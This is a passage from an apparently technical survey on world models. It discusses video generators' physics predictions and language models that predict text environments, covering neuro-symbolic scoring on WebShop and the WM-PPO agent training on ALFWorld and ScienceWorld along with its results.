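This evidence against video generators as world models has two limitations. The exact figures are rough, since the automatic judgments of events agreed with people's in 79% of cases. The test also requires a model to turn a number in a prompt into motion, so a generator could accurately predict how things fall on Earth and still fail because it can't connect "1.62 m/s²" to the motion it describes. Further training gives some support to this second explanation. After fine-tuning on the researchers' 72,000 simulated videos, a model's errors fell, even for types of interaction it hadn't been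 trained on, and adding a component that encodes the numbers reduced them further. But predicting how a robot's slippery gripper will behave requires a model that responds to friction, and as of November 2026 the tested models don't do this reliably.

### Language models of text environments

Some environments consist entirely of text. The agent types a command such as "open cabinet 2", and a program prints what happens. A language model can learn to predict the printed text, and many papers call it a world model that predicts the "next state". The program has a state in the strict sense, a record of where every object is and whether each door is open, but the language model doesn't receive this record as input.

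Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, loosely define a world model as a predictor of the next state and reward, and say in a footnote that they don't distinguish states from observations. An appendix gives a more careful definition, in which the model predicts the next observation and the reward from the action and a "belief state". This belief state is text containing the task and as much recent history as fits, not a probability distribution over states.

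Their system combines a language model with short Python rules. The language model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each candidate for the next text. The rules add up to a score $E_i$ for the same candidate, and the system chooses the candidate with the highest

$$\tilde p_i=p_i\,e^{\gamma E_i}$$

where γ sets how strongly the rules count. In the simulated shop WebShop, for example, one rule says that clicking "buy now" fails if the current page has no such button. On multiple-choice questions about what WebShop will show next, a model with 4 billion parameters got 47% right after ordinary training and 93% with the rules. The wrong options came from the mistakes of a small language model, which may have made the questions unusually hard for similar models. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 68% to 71%.

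A paper from November 2026 keeps the different meanings of "state" apart. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, train agents on ScienceWorld and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. They distinguish:

- the simulator's internal state, which no model sees;
- the state $s_t$, which is the content of the agent's prompt: the goal, the current observation, the last five observations and actions, and a list of available actions or objects;
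- the predicted observation $\hat o_{t+1}$, which is the text that the world model expects next.

The world model predicts only the observation. A fixed procedure C then assembles the next prompt:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=C(s_t,a_t,\hat o_{t+1})$$

It appends the action and the predicted text to the prompt and drops the oldest step, so the prompt is a history cut to a fixed length. Gao and colleagues say they treat the prompt as sufficient for predicting success, which is an assumption. If the agent saw a mug in a drawer eight steps ago, the prompt may no longer mention the mug.

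Partial observability lowers the accuracy of the world model in ALFWorld. On new data, 99.7% of its predictions were exactly right when the next text followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% were when the text revealed objects the agent hadn't seen, as when it opens a cabinet for the first time. The contents of a closed cabinet are already fixed, but the prompt doesn't contain them. Because the environment is deterministic, a predictor given the simulator's internal state could in principle be right every time.

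In such cases, a correct prediction gives a probability for each possible text, but the world model here outputs only one text. Suppose a closed cabinet contains the needed mug with probability 0.3, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if the mug is there and 0.4 if it isn't. Opening the cabinet then leads to success with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the model predicted only the most likely text, "no mug", the agent would estimate its chance of success as 0.4.

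### What the predictions are for

The world model in this system learns from the printed text, with no separate reward signal. A second network, the critic, evaluates the predicted texts. It learns from rewards to estimate the chance of eventual success. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task within 40 steps. In ScienceWorld, though, the printed text includes a progress score, so the world model receives some information about success through the observations.

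One of the ScienceWorld tasks shows why the critic is needed. The agent has to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. If it focuses on air, the episode continues, but the task can no longer be completed because air can't be moved into a box. Even a perfect prediction of the next text would not reveal the mistake. The critics estimated a 3% to 34% chance of success for focusing on air and a 54% to 80% chance for walking to the hallway. When the researchers continued the game from each point, the agent succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on air and in 19 of 24 after walking to the hallway.

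Gao and colleagues first tested whether such comparisons help an agent choose. At each step in ALFWorld, a partly trained agent proposed four actions.

| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of the text predicted by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value of the text predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
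| Critic's value of the text that the environment really printed | 70.4% |

Their full method, WM-PPO, uses the comparisons during training. The agent carries out its first proposal, the world model predicts the result of each proposal that differs from it, and training makes the action with the best predicted result more likely. Because the critic can be wrong, especially when two actions have similar values, the researchers also replay some episodes up to a random step, have the agent try a different action there, and continue to the end. They then weight each comparison according to how well earlier comparisons with a similar margin agreed with the real outcomes.

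WM-PPO extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. With a similar number of real steps, PPO completed 63.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and WM-PPO completed 87.5%. On ScienceWorld, PPO reached 39.3% and WM-PPO 52.9%. But training WM-PPO took about three to four times as much GPU computing. When the world model stopped learning after its initial training, success was only 76.3% on ALFWorld and 38.7% on ScienceWorld, because the agent kept reaching situations that were not in the model's training data.

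These gains don't all come from predicting what happens next. Gao and colleagues also trained a version without a world model, in which a network learned the value of each action directly. It reached 84.4% on ALFWorld and 46.1% on ScienceWorld. The closest matching version with a world model, which leaves out one extra training signal for the critic, reached 88.4% and 47.2%. These differences are small, given that the results without a world model varied by several points between training runs. The world model had a clearer advantage in comparing actions. Where the estimated values were furthest apart, the version with a world model ranked the better of two ScienceWorld actions higher 85% of the time, compared with 76% for the version without one.

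Other text agents keep a world model and consult it before each decision. WM-PPO removes both the world model and the critic after training, and the policy acts alone.
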